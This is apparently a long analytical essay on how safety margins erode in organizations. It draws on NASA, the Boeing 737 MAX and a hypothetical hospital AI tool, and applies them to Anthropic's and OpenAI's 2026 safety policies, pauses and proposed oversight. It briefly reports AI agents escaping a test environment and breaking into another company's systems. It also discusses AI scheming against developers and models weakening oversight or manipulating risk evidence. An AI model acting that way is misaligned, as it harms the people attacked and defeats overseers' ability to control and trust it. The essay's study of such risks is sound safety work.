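Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations building AI are prone to drift even if everyone in them means well. Three of the four mechanisms they describe are familiar from NASA. Production pressure comes from competition between a few companies and between the United States and China, and it makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance, because when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take that as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on releases.

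The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, and their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a rival airliner, the A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new airplane. If regulators certified the modified airplane as a variant of the 737, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

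The larger engines changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first intended it only for rare cases when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, the company gave the software more control over the airplane and made it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners because of faulty sensor data, and both crashed.

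The FAA was responsible for certifying the airplane, but Boeing employees acting as its authorized representatives did much of the safety analysis. This made some sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the airplane best. But after decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA's trust in Boeing had replaced independent checks. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

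Barkett and colleagues see similar self-certification at AI developers, which write the safety policy, test the model against it and decide whether it has passed. Outsiders find it hard to check the result because the necessary expertise builds up inside the companies. "Erosion" doesn't quite fit here, though, because the AI companies' policies began as voluntary promises, with much less outside oversight to lose than in aviation. The FAA had its own engineers and could refuse to certify an airplane, and it gave up part of that protection.

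AI companies also discuss the risks of their work far more openly than Boeing or NASA did. Barkett and colleagues accept this but argue that awareness does not prevent drift if the organization's structure stays the same. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI. But Stan reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that both companies also released flagship models and filed to go public in the same two weeks.

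### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers resign and companies rewrite their policies when standards are slipping, but both can also happen when an organization is learning under difficult conditions.

They suggest that the direction and timing of many policy changes can partly show whether a company is learning or drifting. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. Drift should also make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses that let a company relax its rules because of competitors, while learning should produce "qualified or strengthened" thresholds.

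That last prediction is hard to use, because a company can qualify a threshold either by making it more precise or by adding exceptions. Timing is also hard to use as evidence, because competitive events are so common in this industry. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. If important competitive events happened at random, about once every two weeks, the chance of at least one in the two weeks before any given revision would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. About five of the eight revisions would then follow an event within two weeks by coincidence, and there would be about a 14% chance that seven or more did. Timing alone would be fairly strong evidence of drift only if all eight revisions followed a competitive event that closely, which would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

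An event can both increase commercial pressure and provide new information about what AI can do, as when a rival releases a model that can break into well-defended computers. So an analyst has to look at what each change to a company's safety rules did and the reasons the company gave, as well as the date.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced that policy in February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic does not commit to adopting the second group unilaterally.

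Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial that the company supported were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

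The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth, though Anthropic had hoped they would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organization RAND, for example, had described the security needed to stop the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

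The evidence is mixed by the criterion that Barkett and colleagues propose. The ambiguous test results are safety information, but the fear of falling behind is a competitive concern. The company says it added safeguards as a precaution because the results were ambiguous, as one would expect if it were learning. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also a good reason to keep a promise to stop.

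The new policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must now publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. In safety control terms, the company weakened a constraint and improved the feedback. Better feedback helps outsiders object, but a report of high risk does not by itself oblige anyone to stop.

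Anthropic also made the change openly. It says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided against this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such an open change is unlike normalization of deviance and closer to the official decisions that changed Ontario's water testing, which were just as public and still removed a protection.

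Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the dropped promise in a list of actions that he thinks conflict with the company's stated concern for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that chief executive Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included aggressively filtering biological content and delaying a model. In thezvi's view, the company sacrificed a good deal by making those choices, and none was a scheme to gain an advantage. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may make large sacrifices in one area while relaxing its rules in another.

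Anthropic has made some further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. When two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard if the other does, they can both keep their promises without either adopting it. To change that, one company has to adopt it first, or someone has to be able to make both adopt it together.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

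Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger safeguards once AI can automate most of the work of AI research. Under Version 3.4, this threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if AI capabilities advance by two normal years' progress in one year, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a year of doubled progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

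In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This sounds close to the second condition, but doubling the speed of development does not necessarily double progress in what models can do. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met.

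Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. An update could make a threshold stricter, looser or simply clearer, so anyone applying the test would have to compare the old and new wording.

Kroll and colleagues use a banking example to show why such changes deserve attention. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its updates, but the banking case illustrates how revising a measure can hide a danger that remains.

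### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Since at least April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Barkett and colleagues would expect this kind of clause to become entrenched under drift. They also cite Coggins and colleagues, who concluded that the 2025 framework does not guarantee any measures to reduce risk.

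OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from September 1, 2026, announced the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards from OpenAI.

By then the company was already rewriting the framework. In July, AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI also paused some of its training after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI made these changes within weeks of getting new safety information, as an organization should.

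OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes stricter procedures. The company now requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, but it also says its internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, which leaves some discretion over how much scrutiny each one receives.

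OpenAI's written rules can change before its models do. On October 29, it reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Anyone who treated the document as a description of those models would therefore have a partly inaccurate picture of them.

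### What the pauses of 2026 can show

OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively. It had made the decision without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

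Anthropic announced a delay on November 30. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, which is a different restriction because a company can train a model without releasing it.

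Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, though Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The table sets the main changes beside the events that might explain them.

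| Date in 2026 | Change | Safety information | Competitive circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to stop | Ambiguous tests of what its models can do | Concern that rivals would continue |
| August | OpenAI begins rewriting its framework and pauses some training | The July break-in and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | A pause risks losing ground to rivals |
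| By November | OpenAI requires safety cases and holds back a model | Lessons from the July break-in and further safety work | OpenAI reports a competitive cost from pausing training |
| November | Anthropic postpones pre-training | Thousands of internal security issues, but no incident by its account | A stock market listing 11 days earlier |

Only the February change relaxed a commitment. The later changes made the companies lose time to their rivals, which is hard to explain by competition alone. These changes are the best evidence that safety rules have not simply declined.

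But they also fit Cook and Rasmussen's account, in which people become stricter after an accident and then gradually relax. OpenAI's response to the July incident fits the first part, but it is too early to see the second. Anthropic's delay is more informative here if, as the company says, no incident prompted it.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If Rasmussen is right about cost pressure, people will suggest monitoring fewer tasks or using a method that needs less computing. Outsiders can watch for these changes. Some may be sensible, so researchers would need to know whether the reduced monitoring still catches as much.

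A pause also does not determine how fast a company moves once it resumes. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared the help that AI now gives to AI research to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and can suddenly go 200. He said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90. In this comparison, the company gives up more than half of the available speed but still moves 50% faster than before. If its safety checks took as long as before, it would travel 50% farther between one check and the next.

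### What outsiders can check

On the day he announced the delay, Amodei also proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed organizations would test frontier models. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if they found the risk unacceptable. Independent evaluators would also work inside the companies, with access similar to employees'. Unlike the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, these evaluators would not be employees of the companies they evaluated, but they would still depend on those companies for much of their information.

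Calvin said that the bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block dangerous systems. thezvi judged the bill stronger than another federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. A new national rule can therefore add oversight or replace stricter rules with weaker ones, depending on details that a general call for regulation leaves out.

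OpenAI proposed a different arrangement at about the same time. InfoCom reports that the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a limit. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. It prefers to measure capability mainly by *perplexity* (how well a model predicts the next part of a text), combined with other evaluations.

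A regulator can compare a model's perplexity with a numerical limit, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that used these values would depend on the company's own measurements, much as Ontario's environment ministry relied on Walkerton's own chlorine readings, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI's figures are false.

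Outside reviewers can find problems even with limited access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They could not determine whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

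They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The answer affects how many people could misuse the model or rely on it too heavily, and what supervision they would need. Without a description of that supervision, nobody could later measure whether it had weakened.

### Relying on AI to keep AI safe

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware enough of its own situation, and tests suggested it was not capable enough.

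The reviewers looked for ways harm could still happen. In what they call *precursor pathways*, one model weakens the company's safety arrangements and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this intentionally, but the reviewers also describe how the arrangements could weaken without bad intentions, as people come to rely too much on AI and the organization drifts.

A hypothetical safety team illustrates how this could happen. At first its engineers read the records of a model's actions, and an AI tool helps sort them. The tool works well, so after a year the engineers read only the records it flags. Experienced people leave, and the newcomers have never read the full records. When a more capable model behaves in a way the tool does not detect, nobody on the team knows what to look for. The first model never did anything wrong, and its safety case could have been correct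 throughout. A safety case for the second model would fail if it assumed that the engineers could still supervise as well as before.

This loss could matter even if the second model were bad at deception. DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers point out that in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update caused so much damage without any deception because it had privileged access and ordinary checks failed.

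The reviewers identified these pathways by brainstorming and analysis and did not observe DeepMind's staff losing their understanding, so this is a warning about a possible kind of drift. The Polish colonoscopy study makes it more believable that people can perform worse without AI after working with it, but that study had serious limitations and concerned a very different task.

AI companies are already giving AI more safety work. In October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company's August risk report includes a review, written by its model Claude, of the risk assessment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its test environments.

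These tools may well make the companies safer, since an automated attacker can try far more methods than a person can. But there is a problem if the staff can no longer judge whether the tools have missed something. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in Version 3.4, noting that highly capable AI might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation, but this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

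## Detecting and halting the loss of margin

A safety team can lose the ability to supervise its AI systems without anything going wrong at the time. Halting that loss requires someone who notices that the margin is shrinking and has the authority to restore it.

### Rasmussen's three remedies

Rasmussen compared three ways to keep work inside the safety boundary. Managers can widen the margin, campaign for safety, or make the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

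People may use up the extra room that a wider margin gives them. Rasmussen cites traffic studies in which people adapted to anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in ways that offset the expected safety gain. Some psychologists call this *risk homeostasis* and think people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived danger steady. Rasmussen thought drivers respond to how the car handles near the point of losing control, not to an abstract sense of risk. Either way, a redesign can reduce safety if it leaves people less room to recover once they have adapted to it.

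Suppose the supplier improves the hospital's AI tool so that it misses 8 urgent scans in 100 instead of 10. If the human reader still catches 80% of those misses, only 1.6 in 100 go unnoticed, down from 2. But managers may respond by giving the reader more scans. If the heavier workload lowers the reader's catch rate to 75%, the hospital misses 2 in 100 again, and the whole safety gain has gone into reading more scans. People do not always use up the whole gain, though. Airlines became much safer over three decades of commercial pressure.

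A safety campaign works only while it lasts. Rasmussen credited such campaigns with the high level of safety that industry had already reached, but he expected further improvement to depend on measures designed for each workplace.

Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible. Analysts would work out where it lies, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. The hospital could show readers their latest test results beside the 70% limit and let them practise on the kinds of scans the tool tends to miss. He thought this might also be more efficient, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. This was his judgement, and he reported no trial comparing the three remedies.

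A visible boundary can also cause problems. A manager who learns that the hospital reaches its limit at 160 scans a shift may schedule 159, leaving almost no margin. If the limit changes, for instance because the follow-up clinic closes, people may keep working close to the old one, confident that it still holds.

### A record of assumptions

Rasmussen wanted to take the boundaries for well-understood hazards from the original risk analysis. Once a regulator accepts the predicted risk, the assumptions behind it become limits on how people may run the plant, so the analysts have to state them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) turn a similar idea into a procedure for finding *leading indicators*, measurements that warn of lost margin before an accident.

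Many companies look for leading indicators that would suit a whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs, minor incidents or staff surveys. Leveson and Thomas say these have not proved particularly effective. They start instead from the assumptions behind one particular system, adapting a method that RAND developed for US Army planners in the late 1980s. For each assumption, someone records how and when to check it, what result calls for action, and who must act. A record for the invented hospital might look like this:

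| Operating assumption | Signal | Threshold | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader catches at least 70% of the tool's misses | Monthly test with hidden scans | Below 75% | The head of radiology cuts the workload and repeats the test |
| The tool misses about 10 urgent scans in 100 | Quarterly test on recent scans that specialists have read | Above 12 | The patient safety officer suspends the tool |
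| The reader has about three minutes per scan | Daily count of scans per shift | Above 140 | The shift manager calls in a second reader |
| All patients are adults | Age on each scan request | Any child | The booking clerk sends the scan to a specialist |
| A clinic sees every patient within two days | Weekly waiting times | Above two days | The medical director has the limit of 3 in 100 reassessed |

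The thresholds have to be set together. If the tool misses 12 urgent scans in 100 and the reader catches 75% of those, the hospital misses its limit of 3. If the reader's threshold were 70%, the hospital could miss 3.6 without either figure triggering action. The workload threshold of 140 scans a shift is consistent with this, because it leaves the reader about 2.6 minutes per scan, and the earlier formula gives a catch rate of about 75% at that pace.

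Leveson and Thomas distinguish *shaping actions*, which keep an assumption true, from *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. Software that blocks a child's scan from being sent to the tool would be a shaping action, and keeping a second reader on call is a hedging action. Shaping actions leave people with fewer things to remember to check.

A signal is useless if nobody has to respond to it. Leveson describes a company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a certain catalyst was inert. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The company's engineers still treated it as inert when they designed another plant, which later had a serious accident too. In Leveson's view, the first explosion should have made them revise the assumption.

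People tend to discount a warning that is stressful or conflicts with their goals, a tendency psychologists call *defensive avoidance*. Leveson and Thomas therefore want organizations to decide how to respond before a warning comes, and perhaps to make someone outside the project responsible for the response. The record can also decay if people relax the thresholds or stop adding new assumptions, so Leveson and Thomas recommend revising it periodically and investigating every accident that no indicator predicted.

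Recording safety assumptions may not take much work. Leveson wrote a specification for the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, including its safety assumptions, alone and in her spare time over a few months. She and Thomas say that, in their experience, documenting assumptions also helped engineers maintain systems without introducing new hazards, but they do not compare accident rates with and without such records.

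### Counting missed cases takes too long

The hospital could simply count the urgent scans that both the tool and the reader miss. Suppose the true rate has risen from 2 in 100 to 3.2, just over the limit. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If *a* is the old rate and *b* is the new one, the number of urgent cases it must audit is about

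cases = (1.645 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*b* × (1 − *b*)))² / (*b* − *a*)².

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.032, this comes to roughly 1,000 cases. At 100 urgent cases a month, the audit takes ten months. During that time the hospital misses about 32 urgent scans, 12 more than at the old rate.

Testing the reader directly is much faster. Someone takes old scans that the tool is known to have missed and hides them among the reader's ordinary work. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 68% raises the share missed from 20% to 32%, and the same formula gives about 77 scans. At four a day, the test takes about 20 working days, and nobody's treatment depends on the result.

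However, the test makes urgent findings several times as common as usual. The 120 routine scans in an ordinary shift contain, on average, fewer than one urgent finding that the tool missed, and the test hides four more among them. This may make readers more alert, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate may then apply only while the testing continues. The test also becomes less useful if readers learn to recognize the old scans or if nobody adds examples of what the tool misses now.

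Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that such tests can expose weak checking, but not whether regular testing makes people check better.

### Measuring drift in software

Software constantly produces measurements, so engineers can try to track its margin directly. Krasnovsky developed a procedure for this in 2026 and tried it on a demonstration application.

When one part of a program calls another and the call fails, the software can try again. A retry may rescue the call, but it also adds work, so engineers limit retries. Krasnovsky's monitoring program counts first attempts and retries and calculates

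margin = permitted share of retries − actual share of retries.

With 100 first attempts and 20 retries, retries make up 20 of 120 attempts, or 16.7%. Under a limit of 50%, the margin is 33.3 percentage points. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20%, the margin for the same data fell to 3.3 points. An engineer who records both the retry percentage and the limit can tell whether a change in margin came from the software's behavior or from a new limit.

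The same distinction would be useful in the hospital. Suppose it begins to miss 2.5 urgent scans in 100 instead of 2, and the regulator raises the limit from 3 to 3.5. The margin is still 1, so a manager who looked only at the margin would overlook both changes.

The monitor also records the direction of change. Two of Krasnovsky's runs reached the same retry share of 16.7%, but the share had been falling in one and rising in the other. The monitor uses the latest direction to calculate which limit the software would reach first if that direction continued, but it cannot predict when.

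Krasnovsky tested the monitor in eight runs of just over three minutes each, while the software's components split, merged or were replaced. The monitor made 304 of a possible 362 assessments, all of them correct. A version that kept its original list of components made only 129 assessments, 48 of which were wrong about whether the software was within its limits. A monitor like this can therefore decay through asynchronous evolution if engineers change the software without updating the monitor's list of components.

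In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor time between 11 components and compared two statistical detectors. Both detected all 250 shifts. The detector that used ratios between components was faster in 207 cases and slower in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. It raised nine false alarms in the comparison runs, while the other raised six. With a stricter threshold, the ratio detector also raised six and was still about 39 seconds faster.

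These results show that a monitor can track movement accurately if engineers have written down the limits and recorded component changes. But the failures in the retry tests were scripted, and Krasnovsky has not shown that crossing the retry limits causes service to break down. The monitor also does not measure the pressures that lead people to change the software.

Earlier detection may not prevent much harm. Krasnovsky cites a study of the monitoring system DriftGuard-SLA in which earlier intervention was associated with less time spent breaking service limits, but the reduction was inconclusive.

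### Reviews, safety cases and expiring approvals

Many assumptions can fail only after a particular kind of change, so they don't need constant checking. Leveson and Thomas call an event that should trigger a check a *signpost*. The signposts they suggest for TCAS are a reduction in the required distance between aircraft or an increase in traffic density. The hospital might list a new scanner, a new group of patients and a change in shift patterns.

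People can bypass a signpost by making changes in small steps. Suppose the hospital reviews its safety analysis whenever the reader's workload rises by 10% or more in a year. If managers add 8% each year, they never trigger a review, but after four years the reader has 163 scans a shift instead of 120, which is over the hospital's limit. Comparing each year's workload with the original 120 would trigger a review in the second year, at 140 scans. The hospital still needs the regular test to catch a reader who slowly loses concentration, because no event would trigger a review.

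At Walkerton, a review after the change of laboratory might have helped, but the reviewers could have overlooked the missing notification rule too.

A safety case can also go out of date. Rasmussen wanted the people who run a plant to keep a "live" risk analysis, using data on how staff and managers perform. He expected this to be much simpler than the analysis done before approval, because it could use measurements of behaviour instead of predictions.

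Suppose the hospital updates its safety case after a test in which the reader catches 59 of 80 hidden scans, or about 74%. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 82%, so the hospital may or may not be within its limit. The safety case should state in advance what the hospital must do when a result is inconclusive. If the hospital has to show that it is safe, it must cut the workload until a larger test shows whether it is within the limit. If somebody else has to show that it is unsafe, it can carry on, as NASA did when its contractor's engineers could not prove that *Challenger* would fail.

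Rasmussen proposed developing the live analysis and gave no results from plants that had tried it. Leveson and Thomas are sceptical about how organizations use safety cases. They describe companies that write long arguments to satisfy a regulator, with little or no effect on the product. Sometimes the people who write the safety documents have little contact with those who run the system. A hospital could update the figures in its safety case every year without changing how its staff work.

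When a hospital's approval to use a tool expires, the hospital must stop using it unless somebody makes a new case for it. A permanent approval would let the hospital continue by default until somebody made a case against the tool.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes giving AI systems digital certificates that would expire and that regulators could revoke, for example after a serious incident. Each certificate would cover a specific deployment, including the model, its intended use and the human supervision. A hospital that cut back this supervision would therefore no longer be running the deployment that the regulator had approved.

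Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and how well outsiders can audit it. In high-risk settings every score would have to reach a minimum, so good records could not make up for poor human control. The scales for risk and third-party effects would presumably have to be reversed, so that low risk gets a high score. Saparning supports the idea by comparing it with the certification of aircraft and medicines, but this analogy is not evidence that it would work for AI.

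When a safety exception expires, renewing it can become routine, much as NASA waived the launch constraint on the O-rings six times in a row. A renewal can also come too late, as any scheduled review can.

### An authority that can say no

These remedies fail unless someone is willing to stop work when the schedule is tight. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, NASA set up an *Independent Technical Authority*, in which senior engineers made safety-related technical decisions. Their managers and budgets were separate from those of the projects they oversaw.

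Dulac, Leveson and colleagues simulated how the new authority might affect the Shuttle program in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005). Their model linked launch rates, budgets, staffing, maintenance and what people learned from incidents. They ran 200 simulations of about 1,000 months each, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

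In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Even in those runs, its effectiveness peaked early and slowly declined, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. In one successful run, a serious incident or accident still occurred after about 71 years, partly because the vehicles and facilities were ageing.

In the other runs, the authority quickly gained influence and then lost it. Accidents brought more money for safety work, but the authority had already lost too much credibility to help much. Overwhelmed staff then issued many waivers to keep the Shuttle flying.

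The 75% figure depends on the 30% range the researchers chose and on a model they built from interviews, accident reports, NASA's plans and their own experience of the agency, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The simulation was more useful for comparing warning signs. In the simulation, the number of waivers increased noticeably only when risk was already rising fast, so the increase would have come too late to serve as a warning.

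The number of problems under investigation responded earlier. Staff can handle more investigations for a while by working faster, but eventually they start cutting corners, their fixes become less effective and the backlog grows. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the most respected engineers, but said more work was needed to find out how well these indicators would perform in the real organization.

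The researchers also noticed a weakness in NASA's plan. The senior engineers were independent, but the "trusted agents" who supplied their information also worked for the projects. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found a similar conflict at a higher level, where some of the officials who oversaw engineering and safety in NASA's deep-space programs also had program jobs that exposed them to cost and schedule pressure.

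Leveson and Thomas cite GAO's work as evidence that a series of small decisions can undermine independence. But NASA defended the double roles, saying that its staff understood the arrangement and had carried it out successfully, so it may have been more a deliberate choice than the result of gradual drift. NASA separated the roles for engineering in February 2018, four months after GAO's report, and for safety in March 2019, 17 months after the report.

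The conflict also predated NASA's technical authority. In fiscal year 1990, the safety offices at NASA's field centers received 90% of their budgets from offices whose projects they oversaw, according to GAO's *Space Program Safety*. More recently, NASA's safety advisory panel listed independence from cost and schedule pressure among its principles for technical authority. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the panel also worried about staff losses and uncertain budgets.

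GAO's 2017 audit is good evidence that an outside body can find a loss of independence and get an agency to correct it. It does not show whether the correction prevented any accidents.

### What the European Union's rules would catch

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these remedies compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under its rules on *post-market monitoring*, a provider (usually the company that developed the system) must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The system also needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

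An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk duties in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products begin on August 2, 2028, according to European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026). That date would probably apply to the hospital's tool if the supplier sells it as a medical device.

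The monitoring duties seem to have started earlier. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting as in force from August 2, 2026. If so, some providers must monitor their systems for more than a year before most other high-risk duties apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so it is not yet clear how regulators will apply the substantial modification rule.

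Applying the definitions to the invented hospital gives the following:

| Change | Substantial modification? | Would the provider's monitoring reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the tool | Yes, if it did not plan for the change and the change affects compliance | Yes |
| The hospital uses the tool on children | Probably, if the provider had it assessed only for adults | If the hospital shares patients' ages |
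| The hospital doubles the reader's workload | Probably not | If the hospital shares staffing figures or reports enough missed cases |
| The reader's catch rate falls | No | If the hospital tests the reader and shares the results |

An organization that uses a high-risk AI system, such as the hospital, can take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system, according to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. But a doubled workload changes neither the system nor its intended purpose.

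The Act comes closer to covering the reader when it requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a reader can have all three and still have only 90 seconds for each scan. Dobbe cites Kak and Green's warning that human oversight can turn into "rubber stamping", with frontline staff taking the blame for failures they could not control.

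It is too early to know how well the monitoring duties work. A provider can collect cases faster than a single hospital can, but it may miss a problem that affects only one hospital. If ten hospitals each report 100 urgent cases a month, the provider has 1,000 cases after one month. But if one hospital's rate rises from 2 missed scans in 100 to 3.2 and the others stay at 2, the combined rate rises only to 2.12. By the earlier formula, the provider would need about 86,000 cases, or seven years of data, to detect that rise. If it examined each hospital separately, it would need ten months of cases from the affected hospital. That hospital could detect the fall in its reader's catch rate in about a month by hiding four test scans a day.
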